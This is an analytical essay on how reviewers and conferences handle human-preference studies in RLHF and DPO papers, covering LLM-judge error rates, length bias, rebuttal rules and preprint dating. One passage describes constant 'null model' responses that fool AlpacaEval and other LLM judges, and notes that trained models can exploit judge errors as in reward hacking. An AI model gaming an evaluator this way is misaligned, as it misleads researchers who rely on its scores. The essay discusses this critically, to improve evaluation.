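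Reviewer 4 changed the score much more, from 2 to 6, even though the authors did not add a comparison the reviewer had asked for. Reviewer 4 had originally complained that the paper was badly organized and left too many details to the appendix, and had asked the authors to include Ziegler and colleagues' method in the experiments, as the closest earlier work. The authors declined, saying that comparisons with other methods based on human preferences are expensive and that readers would learn little about the technique from a comparison with much smaller models. Reviewer 4 then apologized for a misunderstanding, admitted to having "completely underestimated" the work, and moved to acceptance because of its impressive results.

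Reviewer 4 had also said that the authors' close contact with their labelers "cannot be a good contribution". The authors disagreed strongly. They argued that the usual practice of hiring people through crowdsourcing sites and barely talking to them produces data that is hard to train on, and gave Ziegler and colleagues' experience as an example. They believed that training the labelers, monitoring how often they agreed and giving them feedback had been important to the results, but conceded that this is difficult to test by removing one step at a time. I think they were probably right about the labelers, but neither the reviews nor the reply includes a test.

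Reviewer 2 was the only one to give the authors much credit for this work. The reviewer praised how they trained the labelers, and found it useful that they reported agreement among the researchers as well as among the labelers. If the researchers often disagree about which summary is better, readers shouldn't expect labelers to agree much more. But the reviewer couldn't work out how many human judgments the authors had collected, and guessed from a graph that it was at least 64,000. The authors' reply doesn't give the number. Reviewer 2 also asked for a comparison with PEGASUS, another summarization model, and the authors promised more discussion instead. After the reply, the reviewer kept the same score and reported more confidence in it.

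Reviewer 3 asked how the quality and diversity of the labeled pairs affected the reward model. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the method with different labelers, but the authors didn't answer it directly. They disputed Reviewer 3's reading of the news results, which was that the model still needed training on news articles. In a final comment, Reviewer 3 asked for an analysis of which kinds of feedback lead to which improvements, suggested that a journal would suit the paper better, and didn't mention any change of score.

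Reviewer 1 also suggested having labelers rate one summary at a time instead of comparing two. The authors replied that this can work, but that labelers use rating scales differently and their ratings may drift as the summaries change. Comparisons also made it easy to measure agreement, which the authors used for quality control.

The area chair addressed almost none of this in the NeurIPS meta-review, which doesn't mention the labelers, the ROUGE comparison or the lead-3 result. The only change the area chair requested was to move important results out of the appendix.

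### How often each demand came up

The table below groups the 14 reviews by what the reviewers asked for or complained about. A review counts only once in a row, even if it contains several requests of that kind, but it can appear in more than one row.

| | 2017 games (3 reviews) | 2018 games (3) | 2020 summaries (4) | 2020 theory (4) | Total (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little novelty | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
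| Another baseline | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| An ablation or further analysis | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Doubts about simulated people | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A human study of the outputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Details of raters or their task | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Statistical uncertainty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to see how much that part matters. The row for ablations also includes requests to explain a surprising result. The table leaves out complaints about writing and mathematical assumptions. Some of the sorting is debatable. For instance, Reviewer 4 of the summarization paper appears under novelty for complaining that the paper's improvements on earlier work were vague. A stricter count would leave that complaint out.

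Reviewers mostly asked what was new, how it compared with other methods, and why it worked, as they might for any machine-learning paper. They asked much less often about the people whose preferences the methods were meant to capture. The two reviews in the row for raters concern the number of judgments collected and whether labelers should compare or rate. No reviewer asked who the labelers were or whether other people would have chosen differently.

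Reviewers didn't ask for human studies, which is understandable because the game papers could use the game score, the theory paper made no claim about what people would like, and the summarization paper already had human judges. The lack of requests for statistics is harder to excuse, though reviewers may have been satisfied with whatever measures of uncertainty the papers already included.

Three reviewers of the summarization and 2018 papers reported raising their scores, and none cited a new human study as the reason. One put more weight on writing and scholarship, one had a concern answered, and one had misunderstood the paper. Other changes may have gone unrecorded. The area chair of the theory paper mentioned that a couple of reviewers never updated their reviews after the discussion.

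Fourteen reviews are far too few to show what reviewers usually want, and they are not a random sample. All four papers were accepted at the same conference, so the sample excludes any paper rejected for lacking a human study. Christiano co-wrote two of them. The reviews predate InstructGPT, the model OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022 to follow users' instructions, as well as DPO and the widespread use of LLM judges. Reviewers of those later methods may well have asked for different things.

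Someone could make a much larger count from ReviewArena, a dataset of 196,099 reviews of 51,529 papers at seven conferences from 2020 to 2026, by picking out the papers on human-feedback methods and sorting their reviews into the same rows. The dataset is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. It covers NeurIPS from 2021 to 2025 but has none of the 14 reviews above, because NeurIPS didn't use OpenReview for them. ICLR would be the best place to start, since its rejected papers are public too. However, the dataset has only about 22,500 ICLR papers from seven years, not many more than ICLR received for 2026 alone, so it is worth checking which ones are missing. Changes of mind would be easier to follow at NeurIPS 2025 than in other years, because those records include a final justification and note whether the reviewer revised the review.

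A human study in a published paper, such as the one in the DPO paper, doesn't show that a reviewer requested it, because authors often run human studies without being asked. ReviewArena includes the text of nearly every paper, which makes it easy to wrongly infer reviewers' requests from the papers themselves. For example, the summarization paper's published abstract states that people preferred the results of optimizing the reward model to those of optimizing ROUGE. This looks like a response to Reviewer 1, but the authors' reply shows that they had run that experiment before Reviewer 1 asked.

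## When a language model stands in for human raters

GPT-4 produced almost all of the win rates in the DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues also asked people to judge a few hundred pairs of summaries, but only to check that GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for human raters.

The main reason for using GPT-4 was the cost of collecting human preferences. The German organization appliedAI gave this explanation in its commentary *direct preference optimization*, but it also found the experiments rushed and thought such strong claims needed very strong evidence. Still, GPT-4 let the authors compare several methods at a range of sampling temperatures (a setting for how randomly a model picks its words), at successive points in training, and on news articles as well as Reddit posts. Doing this with people would have taken far more judgments than the 600 or so they collected.

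By 2024, authors could use ready-made benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, in which a language model judges answers to a fixed set of prompts. The benchmark's developers have often already checked the judge against human ratings. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several improvements to DPO, describes AlpacaEval as validated against 20,000 human annotations and uses its default judging template. Those annotations predate RainbowPO's models, so they show only that the judge agreed with people about other models' answers.

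### DPO's human study

The raters were 25 volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, mostly in computer science. Each was given 25 pairs of summaries to judge in an online survey, but one volunteer finished too late to be counted. One summary in each pair came from the researchers' RLHF model, trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and run at temperature 0, its best setting. The other came from the DPO model, the starting model, or the same PPO model at temperature 1, where its summaries were much worse.

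The authors drew 150 pairs for DPO, 125 for the starting model and 100 for PPO at temperature 1. They assigned one person to each of the starting model's pairs and two people to each of the others. Excluding the volunteer who responded late, this produced 600 judgments. The authors dropped the ties, which made up about 1%.

GPT-4 judged the summaries with two different prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better captured the important information in the post. The concise prompt also asked which was more concise, because GPT-4 with the simple prompt favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

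| Against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | Starting model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments, without ties | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate with people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate with GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate with GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 (simple) agrees with people | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 (concise) agrees with people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
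| People agree with each other | 65% | not measured | 87% |

The original table labels its first row "N respondents", which makes the study look much larger than it was.

When GPT-4 compared DPO with PPO, DPO lost under the simple prompt and won under the concise one. People preferred DPO, and the DPO paper sensibly used the concise prompt for its main results because that prompt's win rates were generally closer to people's. Agreement rates in this comparison would have favored the simple prompt, under which GPT-4 agreed with people more often (70% against 67%) even though it preferred PPO overall.

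Rafailov and colleagues defend using GPT-4 as a judge on the grounds that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This standard is lower than it sounds, because if two people agree on only 65% of pairs, a judge that always picked the more popular summary could agree with individual raters up to about 77% of the time. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on PPO at temperature 1 is even weaker evidence, since a judge that always picked the summary PPO didn't write would have scored 83%.

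The human win rate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for DPO's 58% win rate is about 51% to 65%, after accounting for most pairs being judged twice. The counts suggest that each volunteer judged only one of the three matchups, in which case only 11 people compared DPO with PPO.

The study covered only Reddit summaries, so the paper's results on news and dialogue rest on GPT-4's judgments alone. One of the paper's dialogue examples shows the risk. Asked "what is 7 plus 2", the DPO model answered 9, followed by a lot of rambling. GPT-4 chose the reference answer, 11, which a human labeler had once preferred to some alternative.

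It isn't clear whether Rafailov and colleagues ran the human study before they saw their reviews. Their conference version and their December 2023 preprint have the same table, but both came out after the rebuttal period, which NeurIPS (2023) held from August 2 to 10. If the table is also in their first preprint, which they posted on May 29, 12 days after the submission deadline, no reviewer prompted it.

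In the May abstract, Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "improves response quality" in summarization and single-turn dialogue, and the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings still has that wording. By December, they had softened it to "matches or improves". The human results were the same in the NeurIPS and December versions, so a reader who quotes the proceedings quotes a stronger claim based on the same human evidence.

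### How a judge's errors become a lead

Agreement can mislead because it lumps together two kinds of error. Suppose people prefer the new method's answer in a share $w$ of comparisons. The judge misses a fraction $a$ of those wins, and wrongly awards the new method a fraction $b$ of its losses. Then

$$\text{observed win rate} = w(1-a) + (1-w)b$$

Suppose people have no overall preference, so $w$ is 50%, while $a$ is 12% and $b$ is 28%. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the judge gives the new method 440 of its 500 real wins and 140 of its 500 real losses. The judge agrees with people 80% of the time, yet the new method appears to win 58%. Adding prompts makes the result more misleading, because the confidence interval shrinks while the error stays the same. With 10,000 comparisons, the interval would be 57–59%, which would look like strong evidence that the new method is better even though people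 have no preference.

Equal errors have the opposite effect. If $a$ and $b$ are both 20%, a true win rate of 60% becomes $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2$, or 56%. If both errors equal $e$, the win rate's distance from 50% is multiplied by $1-2e$. The better method still comes out ahead as long as $e$ is below 50%, but detecting its lead takes more comparisons, nearly three times as many when $e$ is 20%.

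The figures from DPO's human study are enough to work out both error rates, treating each person's pick as correct:

| Model compared with PPO at temperature 0 | GPT-4 prompt | Wins missed ($a$) | Losses wrongly awarded ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Simple | 35% | 23% |
| DPO | Concise | 32% | 35% |
| Starting model | Simple | 45% | 6% |
| Starting model | Concise | 37% | 9% |

For DPO, the concise prompt produced about as many errors as the simple one, but they were split much more evenly for and against DPO. Its win rate was therefore closer to the human raters', even though it led to agreement with them less often.

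The starting model did worse with GPT-4 as the judge than with people, under both prompts. PPO beat it 57% to 43% when people judged and 68% to 32% when GPT-4 judged with the concise prompt. A paper that reported only the GPT-4 result would make training on preferences look much more beneficial than these raters found it. Some of this gap may arise because GPT-4 is more consistent than people. If raters lean slightly toward PPO on most posts, their individual picks on those posts will split almost evenly, while a judge that always follows the lean will pick PPO on every one of those posts. But consistency can't explain why GPT-4 ranked DPO below PPO with the simple prompt when people ranked it above.

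With known error rates, anyone can solve the formula for the true win rate:

$$w = \frac{\text{observed win rate} - b}{1 - a - b}$$

The error rates used in the correction have to come from the same pair of models. Correcting DPO's 54% with the concise prompt's error rates for the starting model would give a win rate above 80%, but the win rate from human raters was 58%. A judge validated on one pair of models can therefore be badly off on another, even with the same task and prompt.

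### Long answers and constant answers

The best-known evidence of bias in LLM judges dates from 2023 and 2024, when GPT-4 was the usual judge, and the exact numbers may not hold for newer models. Much of this evidence concerns length. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that the win rates of 13-billion-parameter models against an older OpenAI model had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens (words or pieces of words) in their answers. Stronger models may also give more informative answers, so the correlation may not be entirely due to bias. But human-feedback training tends to make answers longer, by more than the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers in the training data. If the judge favors longer answers, it will score the method higher partly because of the added length.

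Dubois and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). As *RainbowPO* explains, their benchmark fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{judge picks the model's answer}) = \sigma(\text{model term} + \text{length term} + \text{instruction term})$$

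Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of which answer the judge would have picked if both had been equally long. Averaging these estimates over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. Controlling for length raised the benchmark's Spearman correlation with the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Spearman correlation measures how similar two rankings are, and 1 means they are identical.

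A correlation of 0.98 is good evidence that the benchmark can tell strong models from weak ones, but poor evidence that it can rank two methods that perform almost equally well, as the methods compared in preference papers usually do. If the benchmark swapped first place with second on a leaderboard of 20 models, third with fourth, and so on, it would get all ten of those pairs wrong and still have a Spearman correlation of 0.985 with the leaderboard.

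The correction for length is also incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to obey length limits, then varied the limits. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of that difference may reflect quality, since an answer can be too short or too long to be useful. But changing the length instruction shifted the win rate by six points, which is as large as many of the improvements that authors claim for new methods.

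*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported a more extreme result. It tested "null models" that give the same irrelevant response to every prompt, and one achieved an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. Null models also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. People would presumably almost never prefer such a response, so $w$ is close to zero and nearly all of the win rate is $b$.

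This attack was deliberate, so it doesn't suggest that honest authors' win rates are fake, but it does show that a judge that agrees reasonably well with human raters on ordinary answers can fail completely on unusual ones. Training can produce unusual answers unintentionally, especially if authors use the same judge to label training data or choose settings. The model can then learn to exploit the judge's errors, as it would a reward model's errors in reward hacking.

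### Tests for replacing a rater

Judges have improved since then, though even GPT-5.5 fell short of human experts in the user-interface study described earlier. Researchers have also developed formal tests of whether a language model can replace a human rater.

The best-known test of whether a language model can replace human annotators is the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does. Calderon and colleagues tried it on ten datasets with six language models and four prompting techniques. Some models passed some of the time. Closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones, and the quality of the models' judgments varied with the prompting technique.

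The alt-test requires the same people to annotate every item, which is rare in crowdsourced studies. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed.
2. For each item, draw a fixed number of human judgments. These form an all-human panel.
3. Replace one of the human judgments on each item with the language model's, to form a mixed panel.
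4. Measure how much the members of each panel agree, and repeat many times.

The language model passes if, after allowing for chance, the mixed panel's agreement is at most a set margin below the all-human panel's. About 100 items are often enough. The test made more correct decisions than existing alternatives in simulations, where the right answer was known. On real data, language models passed in about half the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task. So even in late 2026, authors can't assume a judge is good enough for their task without checking.

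However, passing these tests is not enough to justify a win rate, as DPO's human study shows. Most of its DPO pairs had two human judgments, so the AltRA-Test could compare panels of two people with panels of one person and GPT-4. Two people agreed 65% of the time, while a person and GPT-4 with the simple prompt agreed 70% of the time. GPT-4 would very likely pass with that prompt, even though the prompt led it to pick the wrong winner. These tests check whether a language model can replace one annotator without lowering agreement. When a preference paper replaces every annotator and reports which method won, the judge's errors must also not favor either method.

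### When to accept an LLM judge

There is still a good case for LLM judges. They are cheap enough to compare many settings, which helps authors tune the baselines as well as their own method. Other researchers can rerun the same judge with the same prompt, at least while its developer keeps it available, and AlpacaEval stores past judgments and randomizes output order by default. Researchers can't repeat a human study with the same people seeing the summaries for the first time. LLM judges are also reliable enough to detect large differences. Human raters and GPT-4 both put PPO at temperature 1 far behind, whichever prompt GPT-4 was given. Human raters also make mistakes, such as missing factual errors in confident answers, so a judge that disagrees with them isn't always wrong.

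When one method leads by a small margin, readers should look for human judgments of both methods on a random sample of the same prompts. A general validation of the benchmark is not a substitute, and neither is a human check on a different task. The paper should report the human and judge win rates on that sample, along with both error rates, because agreement alone leaves out the most important information.

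The sample also has to be large enough. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs, a check on 100 pairs measures the judge's effect on the win rate only to within about 9 percentage points. A check that small couldn't rule out the bias in the example above, where an even split became 58%. With 500 pairs, the margin is about 4 points.

Authors should name the exact version of the judge, print its full prompt, and explain how they chose that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues did well to report both of their prompts, including the one under which their method lost. If authors try several prompts and report only the most favorable, readers cannot tell. The judge should not have been used to train the models or choose their settings, and authors should randomize the order of the two answers.

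How strict reviewers should be depends on the size of the new method's lead. If the method wins 75% of an LLM judge's comparisons and a check on 500 pairs puts the judge's bias within 4 points, people almost certainly prefer the new method on those prompts. If it wins only 54%, the same check can't rule out that people have no preference, and the authors need a larger human study.

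## What authors may add during the rebuttal, and how to find what they added

When reviewers ask for a larger human study, the authors have about two weeks to run it and report the results. The rules vary by conference. ICLR lets authors add the results to a revised paper, while the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) has told its reviewers not to request new experiments.

### The written rules

Many papers on language models go through ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for conferences in computational linguistics. Authors get their reviews there, then commit the paper and its reviews to a conference. The service's rules are stricter than those of the three big machine-learning conferences.

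| | Length of replies | Revised paper | New results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 10,000 characters per review | No | Allowed, but recommendations rest on the original submission |
| ICML 2026 | 5,000 characters per message, with one reply and one follow-up | No | Not forbidden, but replies are mainly for clearing up misunderstandings |
| ICLR 2027 | Any number of comments, each with a word limit | Yes, with one extra page | Allowed |
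| ACL Rolling Review | Area chairs should read at least the top two replies to each reviewer | Only by resubmitting in a later cycle | Minor ones, in answer to a reviewer |

The NeurIPS rule is the hardest to interpret. Authors can report new results in a rebuttal, but NeurIPS also wants them to use it only to clarify questions from the reviewers and area chair. On a strict reading, authors can use a new human study to answer a question, but not to make up for omitting one that the paper needed.

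In practice, area chairs have some discretion over what authors may add. The list of issues in their first assessment can include a missing critical baseline, and if the authors answer every question on the list, the area chair should be ready to accept the paper. The area chair should also tell authors which requests to ignore, such as unreasonable demands for more experiments. If the problems are too big to fix in a rebuttal, the area chair should say so and suggest submitting the revised work elsewhere. Whether adding a human study late can get a paper accepted therefore depends a lot on whether the area chair sees the missing study as an issue the authors can fix, a request they can ignore, or a problem too big for a rebuttal.

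The format also limits what reviewers can check. NeurIPS authors can't attach files or include links in their replies, though they can send the area chair a link to code if reviewers ask for it. They can describe the instructions they gave raters but can't show a screenshot of the rating page. In 2026, NeurIPS released reviews on July 22 and gave authors until July 27 to write their first reply, followed by a week of discussion. Five days is very little time to recruit people, collect their judgments and analyze them.

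ICML gives authors less space. They have 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, to respond to everything the reviewer raised. In 2025, ICML let authors link to figures, tables, proofs and code, though reviewers didn't have to follow the links. It also asked authors to make all their arguments in the first reply, due on March 31, and to use later messages only to discuss them, so a human study that finished during the second week would have come too late.

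NeurIPS and ICML both let reviewers ask for new evidence and encourage them to say what it would change. On its 2026 review form, ICML asks reviewers for around three to five questions, preferably ones whose answers would likely change the evaluation, with an explanation of how. If a reviewer wrote that a human comparison with DPO would resolve the main concern, later readers can check whether the authors supplied that comparison or something easier.

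### Discouraging new experiments or inviting them

ACL Rolling Review advises reviewers that a paper only needs enough evidence for its own claim, even though they can always think of another experiment. Any further experiments belong under suggestions. A reviewer who thinks an experiment is essential has to explain why the claim depends on it, and authors can report reviewers who don't explain this.

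Reviewers can still ask for a human study, since the same guidelines list "LLM-only evaluation without validation" among the common problems in papers. If authors claim that people prefer their method but report only an LLM judge's win rate, the claim depends on whether the judge agrees with people. A human study would usually be an extra if they claim only a higher score on AlpacaEval.

The rule on what authors may add was unclear until August 2024. In a public thread opened by nschneid (2024), *discussion format of author response*, Jack Hessel, a senior area chair for EMNLP 2024, complained that some area chairs accepted significant new results and others didn't. A maintainer of the site replied that the instructions now allowed minor new experiments, such as an ablation or an extra baseline, but only in direct response to a reviewer's question. A new human study is probably more than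 minor, though a small check of an LLM judge might qualify. Readers of earlier papers shouldn't assume that every area chair treated late evidence the same way.

The rules are this strict because authors can revise and resubmit instead. When ACL Rolling Review introduced author replies, its *In Cycle Author Response* (2022) limited them to clear factual errors and serious misunderstandings, and kept resubmission as the main way to respond to reviews. Authors who resubmit can ask for the same reviewers and must summarize their changes. Returning reviewers should check whether the revision fixed the old problems and generally shouldn't raise new ones. This gives authors more than a few days to design and run a human study, and reviewers can read it as part of a complete paper.

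CoRL went further in 2025, when its *instruction for rebuttal* ruled out new experimental results. It limited the reply to one page, for correcting factual errors and giving clarifications or details that reviewers had requested. Authors could ignore any request for an experiment, and area chairs were not to hold the omission against them. For 2026, CoRL's *New this year* keeps the one-page limit, still for clarification, and doesn't let authors update the paper until after acceptance.

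ICLR raises the page limit from nine to ten during the discussion to make room for new results and discussion. Authors can upload as many revisions as they like before the deadline, and can even change the title and abstract. ICLR says its open discussion allows more interaction between authors and reviewers than other conferences do. To keep the revisions manageable, it compares the revised paper with the original using an automatic tool, pdfdiff, and lets reviewers and area chairs ignore changes that depart significantly from the original.

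Under CoRL's 2025 rule, reviewers had to judge a claim about human preferences on the evidence in the original submission, even if a simple study could have settled their doubts. Reviewers may get that study under ICLR's rule, but the authors will have designed it in a hurry, knowing what result they need. ICLR's rule also gives a big advantage to authors who already have a rating website and a pool of trained raters. Resubmission avoids most of these problems but takes longer, so it seems the best of the three options for a claim that rests mainly on what people prefer.

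### Rules on raters, pay and ethics approval

NeurIPS requires authors who use crowdsourcing or contract work to pay workers at least the minimum hourly rate in the region where the work takes place. For research involving direct interaction with participants, authors must follow their institutions' procedures, such as approval by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks whether a study treats its participants ethically. If no formal process exists, they can use an informal equivalent, such as review by their peers.

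ACL Rolling Review has a more detailed checklist, which it based largely on the one NeurIPS used in 2021. It asks authors who used human annotators whether they reported:

- the full instructions, including screenshots and any warnings about risks
- how they recruited and paid people, and whether the pay was adequate for where those people live
- whether and how they obtained consent
- whether an ethics board approved the study or declared it exempt
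- the annotators' basic demographics and location.

Authors can answer "no" to a checklist item if they justify it, and a "no" isn't grounds for rejection. Submissions that systematically omit the justifications are rejected without review. The NeurIPS handbook likewise tells reviewers that a "no" on some items of its own checklist is typically not a reason to reject.

These five questions are useful, but answering them all doesn't make a study good. They don't cover how many people took part or whether participants knew which model had written which answer, so a study of three well-paid raters with full ethics approval could satisfy all five.

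ICLR and ICML rely more on the authors' and reviewers' judgment. ICLR requires authors to follow its code of ethics but only recommends a written ethics statement for studies involving human subjects. ICML reviewers can flag a missing ethics approval. The area chair then decides whether the matter needs specialist review. If it does, ICML aims to give the area chair two ethics reviews within the rebuttal period.

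These checks work best for a study included in the original submission. ACL Rolling Review collects its checklist on the submission form. The NeurIPS checklist is part of the submitted PDF, which authors can't replace during the rebuttal. If a human study first appears in a NeurIPS reply, reviewers therefore see no checklist answers about it unless the authors volunteer the information. ICML's ethics reviewers would have to start reviewing such a study just as the discussion was ending.

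Ethics approval is hard to get during a rebuttal because boards often take weeks. Authors who produce a human study within five days may already have had approval for similar work or an exemption, or they may have skipped the step. A reviewer can find out by asking when approval was granted and what it covered. The answer will also help show when the authors planned the study.

### The ICLR clock and the 2026 rollback

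At ICLR 2025, for example, reviews appeared on November 12, 2024, and activity peaked on November 25 and 26. If a reviewer requested a human study in the first round and the authors posted it at the peak, they completed the whole study within two weeks. If they posted it on November 14, they had probably started before they saw the reviews.

The next year's discussion ended abruptly after a bug in OpenReview exposed authors' and reviewers' names. ICLR learned of the bug on the morning of November 27, 2025, and OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but a dataset covering 45% of the conference's papers was already circulating. That afternoon, ICLR stopped reviewers from editing their reviews. The next morning, its organizers found that someone had posted public comments on 600 papers, identifying their reviewers.

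ICLR also received reports that people may have known about the bug since November 11, when the discussion began. Any score changed since then could have changed because of a bribe or a threat, and no one could reliably tell which ones had. ICLR considered starting again with new reviewers but decided this would create far too much work. Instead it restored the text and score of every review to what they were at the start of the discussion, finishing by the evening of November 28.

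The rollback removed the reviewers' updated judgments but left the authors' new evidence in place. The new area chairs read the original reviews and the comments that authors and reviewers had posted since. ICLR later described their task as inferring what would have happened if the discussion had continued normally.

The later the authors had posted their evidence, the more this mattered, even if the evidence was good. Suppose they reported a human study on November 18, and two days later a reviewer raised the score from 4 to 8, commenting that the study resolved the main concern. The score would have gone back to 4, but the area chair could still read the comment. If the authors had posted the same study on November 26, the reviewer might never have replied, and the area chair would have had to guess whether the study was convincing.

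ICLR found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to previous years', and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. This is some reassurance about the conference as a whole, but the pattern could look normal even if many individual decisions had changed, as long as the mistakes went in both directions. The similarity also doesn't show whether area chairs gave new human studies the weight the original reviewers would have. For a paper from that year, a low score beside a rebuttal full of new results doesn't mean the reviewer found them unconvincing.

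### Comparing versions

Authors' replies to reviewers aren't always public, and they often summarize a study in a few lines. Preprints can help fill in what's missing, because many authors post their papers online before or during review, and preprint servers usually keep each version with its date. NeurIPS cites these dates as one reason it allows preprints of papers under review.

To date a human study this way:

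1. Write down when the submission deadline was, when reviews came out, when the discussion closed and when authors heard the decision. Use the timestamps on the paper's own review page if possible, because published schedules can conflict. For ICLR 2027, the author guidelines give September 16 as the paper deadline, while ICLR gives September 25 in its call for papers.
2. Download every version of the preprint, including the ones in the middle.
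3. Look for the human study in each version, including the appendix. Searching for "human evaluation", "annotators" and "raters" will find most of them.
4. For each version, record the number of raters, the number of items they judged, the win rate and its confidence interval. For DPO's comparison with PPO, the entry would be about 11 raters, 272 judgments, and a win rate of 58% with an interval of 51% to 65%.
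5. Compare the preprints with the paper that reviewers actually read, if it is public.

The last step is easiest for papers accepted at ICML in 2026, because their original submissions are public. Readers can see what the authors added, but they still need the rebuttal to tell whether it came before or after the decision. At NeurIPS, authors can't revise the paper until after acceptance, when they get an extra page and are expected to respond to reviewers' comments in the text. A study from a July rebuttal may therefore not appear in any version of the paper until autumn.

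*RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) is a good example of a paper whose human evaluation grew. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the preference labels that people supply in RLHF. The authors still used people to judge the finished models.

| Preprint version | What people judged | Main human results |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Summaries | RLAIF beat the starting model 71% of the time and RLHF beat it 73% of the time. RLAIF and RLHF tied at 50%. |
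| December 2023 | Summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue | In helpful dialogue, RLAIF beat the starting model 63% of the time and RLHF 64%. People rated 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. |
| September 2024 | The same three tasks | The abstract now presents "direct-RLAIF" as a named method that does better than ordinary RLAIF. |

In September 2023, the paper's evidence that AI labels could replace human ones came from a single task, but by the December version it came from three. The harmlessness result differs from the other two because it is the share of answers that people considered harmless, so it doesn't show which answers they would have preferred.

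The third version's abstract, from September 2024, describes direct-RLAIF, in which a language model scores answers during training, with no separate reward model. The December 2023 abstract had already reported this experiment without using the name. A reader who compared only the first and last abstracts would therefore date the experiment nine months too late.

The wording of the main claim changed too. In December 2023, the abstract described RLAIF's performance as "comparable or superior" to RLHF's. By September 2024, the wording was "comparable", though the paper still covered the same three tasks. A log of human studies should therefore include the claim each version draws from them, since authors can change the claim without changing the evidence.

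*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is an example of a wide gap between versions. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains a model on individual answers that people have marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need paired comparisons. The first version appeared on February 2, 2024, the day after ICML's paper deadline, and is probably close to what the reviewers read. The third appeared in September, about four months after ICML accepted the paper.

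Anything that is in version 3 but not in version 1 could have entered the preprint at any point in those seven months. Additions that already appear in version 2, from June, became public within about a month of the decision. The authors added the rest to the preprint after the paper had been accepted. The abstracts of versions 1 and 3 both report that KTO matches or exceeds methods based on paired comparisons, but version 3 adds the qualification that no method of this kind is best in every setting.

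Dates alone can't establish that reviewers prompted such changes. The authors may have finished an experiment they had already planned, added results they had left out of the first version, or taken a suggestion from a reader of the preprint or a reviewer at another conference. The dialogue results in *RLAIF* were public two months before ICML's 2024 deadline, so that conference's reviewers can't have prompted them, but reviewers elsewhere could have.

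If a study appears in a preprint posted before the reviews came out, those reviewers didn't prompt it. To show that a reviewer did ask for a study, readers need to find the request in the first-round review and the result in the authors' reply. ICML published no reviews in 2024, so the public can't check the request or the reply for *KTO* and *RLAIF*.

Newer review records make rebuttal additions easier to find. ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers who change their minds to add a short note at the end of the review, so that the original objection stays visible. Since 2026, ICML has required each reviewer to write a final justification explaining whether the rebuttal addressed the main concerns. If a reviewer mentions a human study there that is missing from the original submission, the reviewer almost certainly saw it during the rebuttal.

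## Judging a human study added during review

Authors who add a human study during review, in five days or two weeks, usually have to skip something, and the gaps tend to show in how they describe the study. To judge how much it proves, a reader can check their decisions in roughly the order they made them, from the question they asked to the data they released. The same checks work on studies that nobody rushed, such as those in the *RLAIF* and *KTO* papers.

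### How good human studies usually are

Human studies are often poorly reported even when researchers have months to prepare them. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long pieces of generated text. It checked for 20 details that matter for repeating or interpreting a study, and counted any mention, however vague. The median paper reported seven. Only 9% gave a confidence interval or similar measure of uncertainty, 11% mentioned an ethics review, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median was three raters and 170 items. A rebuttal with no confidence interval is therefore normal for the field, but the omission still makes the result hard to interpret.

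Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, tried to find human studies that other laboratories could repeat. They wrote to authors about 116 suitable papers. Fewer than 5% of these papers gave enough public information for a repeat. Authors replied for 39% of the papers, but even with their help, only 13% of papers were both practical to repeat and well enough documented. The team chose six experiments and found flaws in five, including published figures that made systems look better or worse than they were. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* gives similar estimates, about 5% from public information and 20% with authors' help, but it comes from the same research group, so it isn't independent confirmation. Reiter (2024), who worked on the 2023 study, blames a research culture that puts too little emphasis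 on careful experiments in *common flaws in nlp evaluation experiments*.

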